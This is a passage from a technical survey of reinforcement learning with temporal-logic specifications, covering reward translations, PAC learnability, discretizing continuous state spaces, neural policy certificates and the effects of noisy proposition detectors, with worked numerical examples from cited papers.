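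In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. One task was to reach a safe cell on a grid and stay there without ever entering an unsafe cell, when every move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping sideways. After 100,000 episodes, the learner had found the optimal policy, which takes a detour to avoid a shorter route with a 20 per cent risk. With the same two values, the two-corridor robot would choose correctly for any q above about 0.00009. At the checkpoints, however, it would choose the fragile one whenever p was below about 0.0011. The experiments did not test events this rare, because every outcome of a move on the grid has a probability of at least 0.1.

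This is still true of such translations for model-free learners. Chang and Bansal (2026) write that no fixed value of the parameter can be certified in advance.

### Average rewards

The alternative to discounting is the limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an infinitely long run. For F g, a machine can give reward 0 until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 for a run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 for any other run, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. The long corridor therefore has value 1 for every positive q. Alur and colleagues use this machine for all reachability goals. For safety goals, they use a machine that gives reward 1 at each step until the first violation.

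They also show that this approach fails for "infinitely often b" if the machine reads only the propositions. An engineer could build such a machine from the formula alone, without knowing the environment's states and actions. To rank policies correctly, the machine must give a higher average reward when b holds at every step than when b never holds. Because the machine is finite, there is a smallest such margin. Suppose one action guarantees that b holds at regular but very long intervals, such as once every million steps. The machine then spends almost all its time reading steps without b, and if the intervals are long enough, the average reward is within half the margin of the average for no b at all. With probability slightly below 1, another action makes b hold at every step, and otherwise b never holds. This second action gets a higher expected average reward, even though only the first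 is certain to satisfy the formula.

This left open whether a machine tailored to the states and actions, but not to the probabilities, could work for every LTL goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a machine.

The construction is easier to follow if the transition graph is known. Le and colleagues select smaller end components inside the accepting end components of the product, so that every state in a smaller component has a single prescribed action. Once a run enters one, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the policy takes the prescribed actions, and nothing after the first departure from them. If the machine rewarded every step in an accepting end component, a robot could wait next to a checkpoint forever, never visit it, and still collect the full reward.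 The prescribed actions prevent this because they lead through every state of the smaller component repeatedly.

Without the graph, the machine records every transition that has occurred and selects components from them. If a new transition reveals an exit from a supposed component, the machine updates its selection and resets, even if it had stopped giving rewards. If a policy keeps using the same actions forever, every transition those actions can cause eventually occurs with probability 1, so in the long run the machine rewards only real end components. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best achievable values of the two are equal. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best therefore also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best.

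The record makes the machine exponentially large. For the two-corridor robot, the product has 36 conceivable transitions, so there are about 69 billion possible records, although a run produces only a few of them. When the graph is known, the machine needs at most one more state than the automaton, to mark that the rules have been broken.

Le and colleagues state that their result resolves the open problem, and in substance it does, with one difference. Their machine takes the robot's actions as input, whereas the machines in the original question update their memory from the next state alone. The difference disappears if the environment's state includes the latest action, which a learner can easily add. The result does not contradict the theorem about "infinitely often b", because that theorem concerns machines whose only input is propositions. It also answers another question that Alur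 and colleagues left open, whether a learner that may change the environment can translate LTL into rewards without knowing the probabilities. It can, by pairing the environment with the machine of Le and colleagues.

Average rewards do not restore a PAC guarantee, since they are as sensitive to tiny probabilities as the original goals. Le and colleagues instead prove convergence for an algorithm that returns to discounting. At stage k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². Only finitely many stages fail, as in the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, which uses no rewards. Every finite MDP also has a threshold such that some policy is optimal for every discount factor between the threshold and 1, and that policy is also optimal for the average reward. The threshold is unknown, but γ passes it at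 some stage because γ approaches 1. For the robot, this happens at stage 892 if q = 0.01 and at stage 8,992 if q = 0.001.

### Changing the goal

An engineer can also keep the discount and change the specification to match it, as in geometric LTL, a variant by Littman and colleagues whose operators expire at random. If "eventually g" has a 1 per cent chance of expiring after each step, the long corridor succeeds before expiry with probability 0.50 for q = 0.01, the same as its discounted value earlier. The short corridor is now the correct choice, but a robot that takes it still fails the original specification 10 per cent of the time.

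In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) object that the meaning of geometric LTL is unclear when operators are nested. They study discounted LTL, proposed earlier by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. A policy's value is its expected score.

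Discounted LTL gives nearly the same value to staying safe forever and staying safe for a long time. Suppose one action always keeps a robot safe and another causes an accident with probability 0.0001 at each step. Repeating the first action satisfies "always safe" with probability 1, and repeating the second satisfies it with probability 0. With λ = 0.99, their discounted values are 1 and about 0.99. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return either action, and a PAC guarantee is possible because the learner doesn't have to tell them apart.

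An optimal policy would still be safe in that example, but when early success competes with lasting success, even an exactly optimal policy can fail the original goal. The formula F G up requires a pendulum to be upright from some point on. In discounted LTL, an upright stretch of m steps that starts at step n scores λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), if both operators use the same λ, and a run gets the score of its best stretch. With λ = 0.99, a pendulum that is upright for the first 500 steps and then hangs down forever scores 0.993, while one that becomes upright after 100 steps and stays there forever scores only 0.37. Formulas that no run can satisfy may also have high scores. For example, a run in which p first fails at step 69 scores almost 0.5 on "always p, and eventually not p".

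The PAC algorithm of Alur and colleagues for discounted LTL works because late events hardly affect the score. Two runs that agree on slightly more than the first log ε / log λ steps have scores within ε of each other, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. The algorithm adds the whole history of labels up to that point to the state and applies a PAC algorithm for a fixed deadline. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the deadline is about 300 steps. Even a single proposition then has about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

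If different operators have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory, because the best action can depend on exactly how long the agent has already waited. Alur and colleagues list computing an optimal policy in this case as an open problem, even when the MDP is known. A learning algorithm can therefore have a PAC guarantee for a goal that no known planning algorithm solves exactly. If all the discount factors are equal, a finite reward machine can give every run a discounted total equal to its score, and the standard algorithms apply.

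A fixed deadline also restores PAC learning, but it loses other distinctions between temporal goals. Alur and colleagues note that in the usual version of LTL for finite runs, "infinitely often p" and "eventually always p" both mean that p holds at the last step.

Eventual discounting, introduced by Voloshin and colleagues in 2023, discounts only the steps that earn a positive reward, much like Hahn and colleagues' 2020 scheme. It does not penalize waiting, so it ranks the two corridors correctly for every positive q. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that it preserves optimal behaviour, but Le and colleagues write that it generally does not unless the discount factor suits the MDP. The two checkpoints support Le and colleagues. With a factor of 0.99 and p = 0.001, the fragile checkpoint again scores about 0.91 and the sturdy one 0.9 when the maximum is scaled to 1. Eventual discounting does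 not distinguish infinitely many accepting visits from a large finite number. Jothimurugan and colleagues are right about reachability goals and about any specification that some policy can satisfy with probability 1.

### Which changed goals are learnable

Eventual discounting leaves F g unchanged, so it cannot have a PAC guarantee for that goal. Geometric LTL and discounted LTL do have one. The difference fits Yang's result that uniformly continuous, computable objectives are PAC-learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that computability alone is enough. A program that calculates a run's score to a given accuracy must stop reading after finitely many steps, and by a standard theorem a single computable limit H on the number of steps is then enough for all runs. No program can calculate the score of F g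 this way, because it would have to keep reading any run that had not yet reached the goal.

The learner then works with a deadline of H steps. It receives no reward until step H, when it receives the score the run would have if it continued in some fixed, arbitrary way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues apply it to discounted reward machines, geometric LTL, and the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues with both discount factors fixed.

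In the last case, the guarantee covers the rewards but not the LTL formula behind them. With γ = 0.99999 and a tolerance of 0.05, H is about 300,000 steps. A smaller γ would shorten H but raise the risk of choosing the wrong corridor. Ranking the corridors correctly requires 1 − γ to be below about q/9, which makes H at least about 27/q. An engineer who does not know q cannot choose a safe γ, and H grows without limit as γ is adjusted for rarer and rarer doors.

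The earlier translation by Hahn and colleagues ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. The same proof cannot apply to it without an added discount, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. For F g, every run that reaches the goal is worth 1 and every other run is worth 0, whatever ζ is, so the translated goal is the same as the original and no easier to learn.

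## State spaces that are continuous or not symbolic

The guarantees described so far assume that the environment has finitely many states. This ensures that the planner's computation stops, that there is a smallest non-zero transition probability, and that the learner can return to each state often enough to collect statistics. A robot that measures its position, speed and joint angles has infinitely many states, and a robot with a camera has far too many to list.

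### What finiteness provides

When the state space is finite, the attractor computation stops because every round except the last adds at least one of the |S| states. Suppose instead that the state is a robot's distance from a wall, which doubles at each step and has to reach one metre. The first round adds the distances from 0.5 to 1 metre, the second adds those from 0.25 to 0.5, and so on. Each positive distance is added after finitely many rounds, but the computation never stops.

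Every finite MDP has a positive p_min, even if nobody knows it, because a finite set of positive numbers has a smallest member. An infinite MDP may not have one. Suppose a door's hinge stiffens with use, so that push n opens the door with probability 1/(n + 1). The first n pushes all fail with probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so a robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability 1. If push n instead opens the door with probability 1/(n + 1)², the door stays shut forever with probability ½. Both environments have the same transition graph, so with infinitely many states the graph no longer determines whether a policy succeeds with probability 1.

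Tabular Q-learning, which stores one estimate for each state and action, converges only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Model-based algorithms treat a state as known after a fixed number of visits. If states are sensor readings with continuous noise, the same reading almost never occurs twice, so no state ever becomes known. The number of possible images is finite, but there are more than 10^16,992 greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades. The theorems for finite MDPs still apply, but the sample counts they give are too large to be useful.

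A finite state space also helps when translating temporal goals into rewards. In the translation by Hahn and colleagues, each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. In a finite MDP, the error in the optimal value shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − ζ. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi and Soudjani, 2020) gives an infinite chain where the error shrinks more slowly. From state n, the run falls into a trap with probability 1/n and otherwise moves to state n + 1. All states from 3 onward are accepting. A run from state 2 ends in the trap with probability 1, but the expected number of accepting visits before that is infinite. Reducing 1 − ζ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the error only from 0.037 to 0.006.

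Kazemi and Soudjani recover the faster rate for general state spaces if the expected number of accepting visits, among runs with finitely many, has a bound that holds for all policies. Without this condition, the translation can fail completely. Suppose a robot can charge a battery of unlimited capacity for any length of time and then visit a checkpoint once per unit of charge. No policy visits the checkpoint infinitely often, so the best satisfaction probability is 0. But charging n units gives a translated value of 1 − ζⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, for any fixed ζ.

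### Dividing the space into cells

The usual remedy is to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state. This works if nearby states behave alike. A Lipschitz constant makes that precise by bounding how much the outcome can change per unit of distance between states.

In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020) use this idea to extend a guarantee from a grid to an unknown continuous system. In one example, a heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten time steps, despite normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 degrees. The argument has four steps.

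1. Divide the range into 200 cells, each 0.01 degrees wide, and choose one temperature to represent each cell.
2. Bound the error of a single step. Two temperatures in the same cell lead to two bell curves for the next temperature, with centres at most 0.0098 degrees apart. The curves agree except for about 0.0123 of the probability.
3. Add the errors up to the deadline. By the simulation lemma, ten steps change the success probability by at most 0.123.
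4. Learn a policy for the cells, and use it in the real room by looking up the cell that contains the current temperature.

In general, the error is at most ε = H · w · ℓ, where H is the deadline, w is the width of a cell and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. If ℓ is instead the Lipschitz constant of the next state's density, the formula also includes the volume of the relevant region. For the room, Lavaei and colleagues obtain 0.2468, twice the figure above, because their constant counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it reappears.

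They prove that a convergent algorithm such as Q-learning, if it observes only the cells, converges to a policy within 2ε of optimal. The dynamics can be unknown, but the theorem requires a finite set of control inputs, a deadline, a known Lipschitz constant and a "co-safe" formula, meaning one that every successful run satisfies after finitely many steps.

After a million episodes, the learner estimated its success probability in the room at 0.9698, compared with an optimum of 0.9753 on the grid. The theorem guarantees only that the optimum for the real room is at least 0.7285. With cells 0.05 degrees wide, ε is 1.23, which makes the bound meaningless, although the learner's estimate was 0.9543. A second example, about traffic density, has a much smaller Lipschitz constant, and cells of width 0.01 give ε = 0.016. A finer grid tightens the bound but spreads the same number of episodes over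 more cells. In the traffic example, the learner's estimate was 0.9856 with cells of width 0.01 and 0.9993 with cells of width 0.05, compared with an optimum of 0.9995.

Both examples have only one dimension. With 100 cells per dimension, a system with six dimensions has 10¹² cells. Collecting a thousand samples from each would take 32 years at a million steps per second. Doubling the deadline halves the permitted cell width and multiplies the number of cells by 64. Lavaei and colleagues used a neural network instead of a table for a seven-dimensional model of a car avoiding a highway accident, and their theorem does not cover that case.

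### Cells that merge different states

A grid cell can break the Markov property, the assumption that earlier states and actions do not affect the next transition. Suppose one cell covers two spots in front of a door. From the first spot, each push opens the door with probability 0.1. From the second, the robot cannot reach the handle, so pushing never works. The robot is equally likely to arrive at either spot and stays there while it pushes.

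The first push works with probability 0.05. After 20 failures, the robot is probably at the second spot, and the next push works with probability 0.011. The chance of success therefore depends on the history as well as the cell. The observed success rate also depends on the policy. It is 0.05 if the robot pushes once per visit, but about 0.03 if it pushes up to 20 times.

A planner that uses 0.05 as a fixed probability calculates that a robot that keeps pushing will get through with probability 1. The true probability is ½. Smaller cells make the merged states more alike but do not solve the problem. If a push from the first spot works with probability 0.001, the two spots are almost identical over a single step, but the planner still calculates 1 when the true probability is ½.

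This complicates the theorem of Lavaei and colleagues. Their proof applies convergence results for a finite MDP in which every step starts from a cell's representative point. A simulator can provide such samples, but a learner that follows the real system gets samples from all over the cell. With a deadline of H steps, the resulting error is limited because every state in the cell has nearly the same transition probabilities and the errors add up over only those H steps.

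An interval MDP avoids the problem by bounding each transition probability from below and above. An imaginary adversary chooses new probabilities within these bounds at every visit. Because these choices may depend on the history, they cover every mixture of states that the cell could contain. So a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.8 against the adversary also does so in the real system. For the two merged spots, the bounds are 0 and 0.1. The adversary can always choose 0, so the guaranteed success probability is 0, which is correct but uninformative.

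In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) learn such bounds from samples and a known Lipschitz constant. Suppose the constant is 1 and a robot moves from x to y. If it had started 0.1 metres from x, the same disturbance would have taken it to within 0.1 metres of y. The algorithm therefore draws a ball around each observed endpoint, large enough to contain the endpoints the robot could have reached from anywhere in the starting cell under the same disturbance. A sample counts towards the lower bound for a next cell if its ball lies entirely within that cell, and towards the upper bound if its ball touches the cell. The algorithm then uses binomial confidence intervals to convert these counts into bounds on the transition probabilities.

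They tested the method on a car with a two-dimensional position that had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles, with no deadline. The algorithm used 200 million samples and took 72 minutes to build a model with 144 cells. The guarantee was vacuous until they divided each cell into four or nine parts, which made the balls smaller and allowed different inputs in different parts.

This guarantee does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues about goals without a deadline, because it only gives a lower bound on the learned policy's success probability and does not promise that the policy is close to optimal. A lower bound of 0 is always valid, and the method tends to give that bound for goals that require staying somewhere forever. With nine parts per cell, the car experiment had about 1,300 samples for each part and input. At the confidence level used there, a transition that never occurred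 in 1,300 samples could still have a probability of 0.01. An adversary who can leave the safe region with that probability at every step will eventually leave it, which makes the lower bound 0.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool based on this method. The tool uses one batch of samples to find the likely next cells and an independent batch to estimate their probabilities, and it counts any move outside those cells as failure. It accepts co-safe formulas, but it accepts safety goals only with a deadline. It can also bound the probability of reaching a block of neighbouring cells, which gives tighter results because a ball that overlaps two cells may still lie inside one block. It uses 40,000 cells for a pendulum with two dimensions. Badings and colleagues write that building a sound model from finitely many observations requires knowledge such as a Lipschitz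 constant. The pendulum benchmark stores this constant alongside the equations of motion, but users with a truly unknown system would have to get it elsewhere.

Other recent methods change how the finite model is built. In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) estimate the transition law from trajectories, then account for both learning and discretization errors in the finite model. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) shows how to update the model and its winning states as data arrive, rather than recomputing them from scratch.

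### Neural policies and their proofs

A neural network can compute an action directly from measurements or an image, without a grid. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), learning-based methods can handle complex, high-dimensional data but are often not provably correct.

Convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on storing values in a table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A network uses the same weights for different states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step from the first state to the second moves the first state's estimate from w towards 0.99 · 2w, or 1.98w. If the learner keeps updating on this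 transition, w grows without limit from any positive starting value.

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, gives an early model-free algorithm for LTL goals. It defines an MDP as having finitely many states and relies on the convergence of tabular Q-learning. Later papers by Hasanbeig and others used neural networks to apply the approach to continuous states. Lavaei and colleagues point out that those papers also have theoretical guarantees only for finitely many states and support the continuous case with experiments.

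The theorem of Kazemi and Soudjani covers continuous states, but it concerns the exact optimal value of the translated goal and does not show that training a network will reach it. In their main experiment, a cart had to reach a target zone while staying on a short track and keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright forever. Direct training did not converge within 24 hours, but training that started with an enlarged target zone and gradually shrank it took 44 minutes. The learned lower bound on the satisfaction probability was 0.9526, and the policy failed in 1.03 per cent of 50,000 test runs. From these runs, Kazemi and Soudjani concluded that the policy's true satisfaction probability is almost certainly at least 0.975.

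That conclusion can hold only for runs of limited length. Because the disturbance is normally distributed, it can always be large enough to topple the pole. Under any policy, the probability of failure within the next few steps stays above a fixed positive number. Over an infinite run, the pole therefore falls with probability 1, and the true satisfaction probability is 0.

If the dynamics are known, a certificate can prove that a neural policy is correct even when no theorem covers its training. Akshay and colleagues describe methods in which one program proposes a certificate, usually a neural network, and another searches for states where the certificate fails, which are then used to improve the next proposal. Some certificates prove that a policy reaches its target with probability 1, and others prove an upper limit on the risk of an accident. For example, suppose a function of the state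 is never negative, starts at 1, never rises on average and is at least 20 everywhere in the unsafe region. A standard inequality then implies that the system enters that region with probability at most 1/20.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) mentions CLAPS, a 2023 method that learns neural policies with formal guarantees for combinations of such tasks. Its proofs depend on the model because the verifier must calculate the certificate's average value after each step, which samples can only estimate.

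### New specifications and coarse goals

Some neural policies take the specification as an input, so that one network can handle many goals. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) provides 19 environment variants for testing such policies, with wheeled robots, four-legged robots and a seven-joint robot arm. The table shows how often five methods satisfied finite-horizon specifications, both those similar to the training specifications and unfamiliar ones. Each figure is based on 500 runs.

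| Method | Ground robot, familiar | Ground robot, unfamiliar | Arm, familiar | Arm, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The form of the input probably explains much of the difference. LTL2Action encodes the entire unsatisfied part of the formula, so a longer formula can be unlike any in training. GenZ-LTL gives the network only the current subgoal, which is often similar to those in training even when the whole formula is new.

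No finite run can show that a policy achieves an infinite-horizon goal, so Guo and colleagues measure how often the policy breaks a safety condition. In one task, the ground robot had to keep visiting a blue zone, go to a green zone after each visit, and always avoid two other zones. GCRL-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 44 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 32 per cent and GenZ-LTL in 5 per cent. These rates would be at least as high if the runs were longer. The researchers also controlled teams of robots with policies trained for a single robot. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when each robot had its own task, and in 69 per cent when the robots had to be in the same zones at the same time.

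Working on one subgoal at a time can fail when how a robot reaches one subgoal determines whether it can reach the next. Ambadkar and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-room environment where a robot has to reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap, but entering it still satisfies the first subgoal. The specification is logically correct but too coarse to learn from, because it treats all states in the middle region as equivalent, much as dividing a space into a grid treats all states in a cell as equivalent.

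Their program, AutoSpec, looks for subgoals that the learned policy reaches less often than the user requires. It uses sample runs to try four repairs in turn:

- shrink the target region or enlarge the region to avoid
- add a waypoint
- remove starting states from which the policy fails
- add another route

In the nine-room example, AutoSpec removes the trap from the middle region. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, even if the samples are unrepresentative. For example, AutoSpec shrinks a target region to the part that successful runs have reached, which is always a subset of the original region. However, if the samples are poor, the refined specification may exclude the best policy.

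### What a known Lipschitz constant restores

A learner with a generative model can have a PAC guarantee if the task has a deadline, the state space is bounded, there are finitely many inputs, and a Lipschitz constant for the transition probabilities is known. The constant determines how narrow the cells that discretize the state space must be, and the formula for finite MDPs then gives the number of samples. Enough samples therefore restore the guarantee, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

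If the Lipschitz constant is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, even for a task with one step. Suppose a robot starts at a random point along a wall and must choose between two doors. Invisible stripes of equal width divide the wall, and the correct door depends on the stripe. If there are ten times as many stripes as practice runs, the learner has no information about at least 90 per cent of them. For some assignments of doors to stripes, it succeeds with probability at most 0.55, while an optimal policy succeeds with probability 1. Slightly blurring the edges of the stripes makes the Lipschitz constant finite and hardly changes these figures.

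The learner can still converge by guessing the constant in stages, as Palasamudram and colleagues do with p_min. Each stage uses a larger guess, a finer grid and more samples. As with p_min, samples can show that a guess is wrong but not that it is right.

*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates the constant from data, assuming that the transition density has bounded second derivatives and certain bounded third derivatives. With n samples in d dimensions, the estimation errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), so halving them takes 16 times as much data in one dimension and 512 times as much in six. The result is asymptotic, so a user cannot tell from it when the estimate is accurate enough.

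For goals without a deadline, even knowing the Lipschitz constant does not restore a PAC guarantee. The constant limits how quickly probabilities vary between states, but not how small they can be. A system can therefore have two doors that open with a tiny probability p and a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on p.

If the goal is to reach a target, a learner with a generative model can still converge to the optimal success probability by using a longer deadline and a finer grid at each stage, whether or not the constant is known. This works because the best probability of reaching the target within H steps approaches the best probability of ever reaching it as H grows.

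For goals that require staying safe forever, a learner can fail even to converge to the optimum, even if it knows the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a robot can stand anywhere on a ledge one metre long, but only one point is completely sound. At a distance of r metres from that point, the ledge breaks with probability r at each step, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. A robot that stays at the sound point is safe forever, and one that stays anywhere else eventually falls with probability 1. Moving around does not help unless the robot's position converges to the sound point, which would require knowing where that point is. Finitely many samples can narrow down its location but almost never identify it exactly. However long the learner practises, its policies therefore almost certainly have a satisfaction probability of 0, while the optimum is 1.

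The task becomes learnable again if the robot only has to stay safe for a fixed number of steps, H. It does so with probability at least 1 − ε if it stands within ε/H metres of the sound point. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, that distance is a tenth of a millimetre.

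## Propositions reported by imperfect detectors

The guarantees described so far assume an exact labelling function. On a physical robot, a sensor or image classifier replaces this function and sometimes reports the wrong propositions. These errors persist because the automaton stores only its current state and does not process earlier labels again.

### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose the two-corridor robot has a detector for g that errs independently in 1 per cent of steps. Over 100 steps, all its labels are correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For F g, a single false detection moves the automaton permanently to "done". A robot that waits at the junction for 100 steps therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of being recorded as successful without reaching the goal. A missed detection does much less harm, because the robot stays at the goal and the detector checks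 again at the next step.

For the goal "always safe", a single false "unsafe" report moves the automaton permanently into a rejecting state. Every action then has a recorded value of 0, so a policy that uses the automaton as its memory has no incentive to avoid real danger. A false "unsafe" also makes a robot abandon a task it could still complete, and a false "goal reached" makes it stop too early. If the detector misses a real danger that lasts only one step, that error is also permanent, because later readings cannot reveal the danger.

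If a task has no deadline, a detector that gives a false alarm with a fixed positive probability at each step will eventually give one with probability 1. Every policy then has a recorded satisfaction probability of 1 for F g ("eventually g"), if the false alarm reports g, and 0 for "always safe", if it reports an unsafe state. A learner that treats the labels as correct therefore has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

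Repeated readings help if their errors are independent. A majority vote over three readings then lowers the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent, which raises the chance that 100 labels are all correct from 37 to 97 per cent. Voting helps much less when a camera mistakes a poster for the goal, because it will usually make the same mistake in all three readings.

### Keeping a belief over automaton states

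A learner can keep a probability for each automaton state instead of committing to one. It first has to work out how likely each proposition is, given the detector's reading. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a simulated office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, the chance that there is coffee is only 65 per cent, because the sensor also gives false alarms in the other 106 cells.

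The learner then updates its belief b over automaton states. The new belief in state m′ is

b′(m′) = Σ b(m) · P(σ),

where the sum covers every automaton state m and every set of propositions σ that takes the automaton from m to m′. If the task is to get coffee and bring it to the office, the belief that the robot has coffee is now 0.65. If the robot stays in the same cell and gets the same reading twice more, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96.

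The cell either has a coffee machine or does not, but the formula treats the presence of coffee as a new random draw at each step. A second detection should leave the belief at 0.65 if the sensor repeats its mistakes in the same cell, and raise it to more than 0.99 if the sensor's errors are independent. The formula gives 0.88 in both cases.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how imperfect detectors affect learned behaviour. The agent has a reward machine for its task, but instead of exact labels it has a detector that takes the history so far as input. The paper proves that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. The hidden state consists of the environment state and the reward machine's state. The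 detector is not part of this POMDP because its output depends only on the history, which the agent already has. A better detector can therefore speed up learning but cannot change which behaviour is optimal.

They compare three ways of tracking the automaton:

- The naive method treats the most likely labels as true and tracks a single automaton state.
- Independent belief updating uses the formula above.
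- Temporal dependency modelling predicts the automaton's state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs.

Only temporal dependency modelling can represent the correct belief in every POMDP. Suppose an agent's first observation leaves a 50 per cent chance that a proposition held, and its next observation shows that the proposition never held. The correct belief that it held then drops to 0. The formula cannot produce that drop if the automaton never leaves the state it enters when the proposition holds, because no label moves probability out of that state.

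The table shows what the agents learned to do in three of the four test environments.

| Task | Naive | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and deliver it, with worthless pyrite nearby | Digs once in a pyrite cell and delivers the result | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
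| Finish the chores in a kitchen and leave | Enters and finishes the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Finishes the chores |

In the driving task, the camera faces forward, so the agent cannot see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method always concludes that no violation occurred. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start. Belief updating counts this chance again at every step the agent spends outside the door, so the agent becomes confident that the kitchen is clean without looking inside.

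In the fourth environment, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods worked. The car could reduce its uncertainty by driving closer. Across all four environments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as an agent with exact labels and ended up performing about as well. An agent without the reward machine made little progress in any environment.

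These results depend on exact information during training, although the finished policies ran without it. Li and colleagues trained the detectors for each of the three larger tasks on 2,000 episodes with true labels and true automaton states, and the agents received true rewards as they learned.

### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

A learner that isn't given the automaton has to infer it from the same noisy labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, a program that does this in a loop.

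1. Record the probability of each proposition at each step of an episode, and sample several label sequences that fit these probabilities.
2. Search for a small automaton that explains as many of the sampled sequences as possible, giving more weight to frequent ones.
3. Train a policy with a belief over the automaton's states.
4. If the automaton predicts the outcomes of episodes badly, learn a new one.

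The last step requires knowing for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or was incomplete. Prob-IRM can therefore handle errors during an episode but not errors about its outcome.

In the experiments, a noise level of 0.8 means that 80 per cent of detections are correct, not 80 per cent of all readings. Because coffee is rare, the coffee sensor must be right in about 99.5 per cent of readings to reach that level. Even at 0.5, the noisiest setting in the 2024 experiments, the sensor is right in about 98 per cent of readings.

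In 2024, Parać and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks, with noise only in the sensor for the first event each task requires. Prob-IRM matched agents that had a handwritten automaton, except in the noisiest setting of a task with coffee and mail and the two noisiest settings of a task that required visiting four locations in order. When all sensors were noisy, even the simple coffee task did not finish within 24 hours at a level of 0.5, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

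The 2026 version uses neural policies and adds three tasks with continuous states, in which a ball has to touch other moving balls in a given order. It solved all six tasks at levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, with noise again limited to the first sensors, except for one difficult set of maps for the four-location task at 0.8. An older method that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent network without an automaton never solved the office tasks reliably.

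At a level of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without a labelling error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. On the four-location task, the search for an automaton took 0.2 per cent of the running time with perfect sensors and an average of 27 per cent at 0.8.

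In one experiment on the coffee task, where all the sensors were noisy, agents with a learned automaton did better than agents with the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten automaton, small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up until the program marked the task finished and ended the episode too early. The learned automaton happened to accumulate these chances more slowly.

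### Known noise and a deadline

If the goal has a deadline and the engineer knows how the detector errs, a guarantee is still possible, but noise increases the samples and computation needed. A POMDP with a deadline has finitely many possible histories, so treating each history as a state turns it into an ordinary MDP with a deadline. That MDP is PAC-learnable if the learner can find out how often its practice runs succeed. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the deadline. With two actions and two possible readings, there are about a million histories of 10 steps and about 10⁶⁰ of 100 steps.

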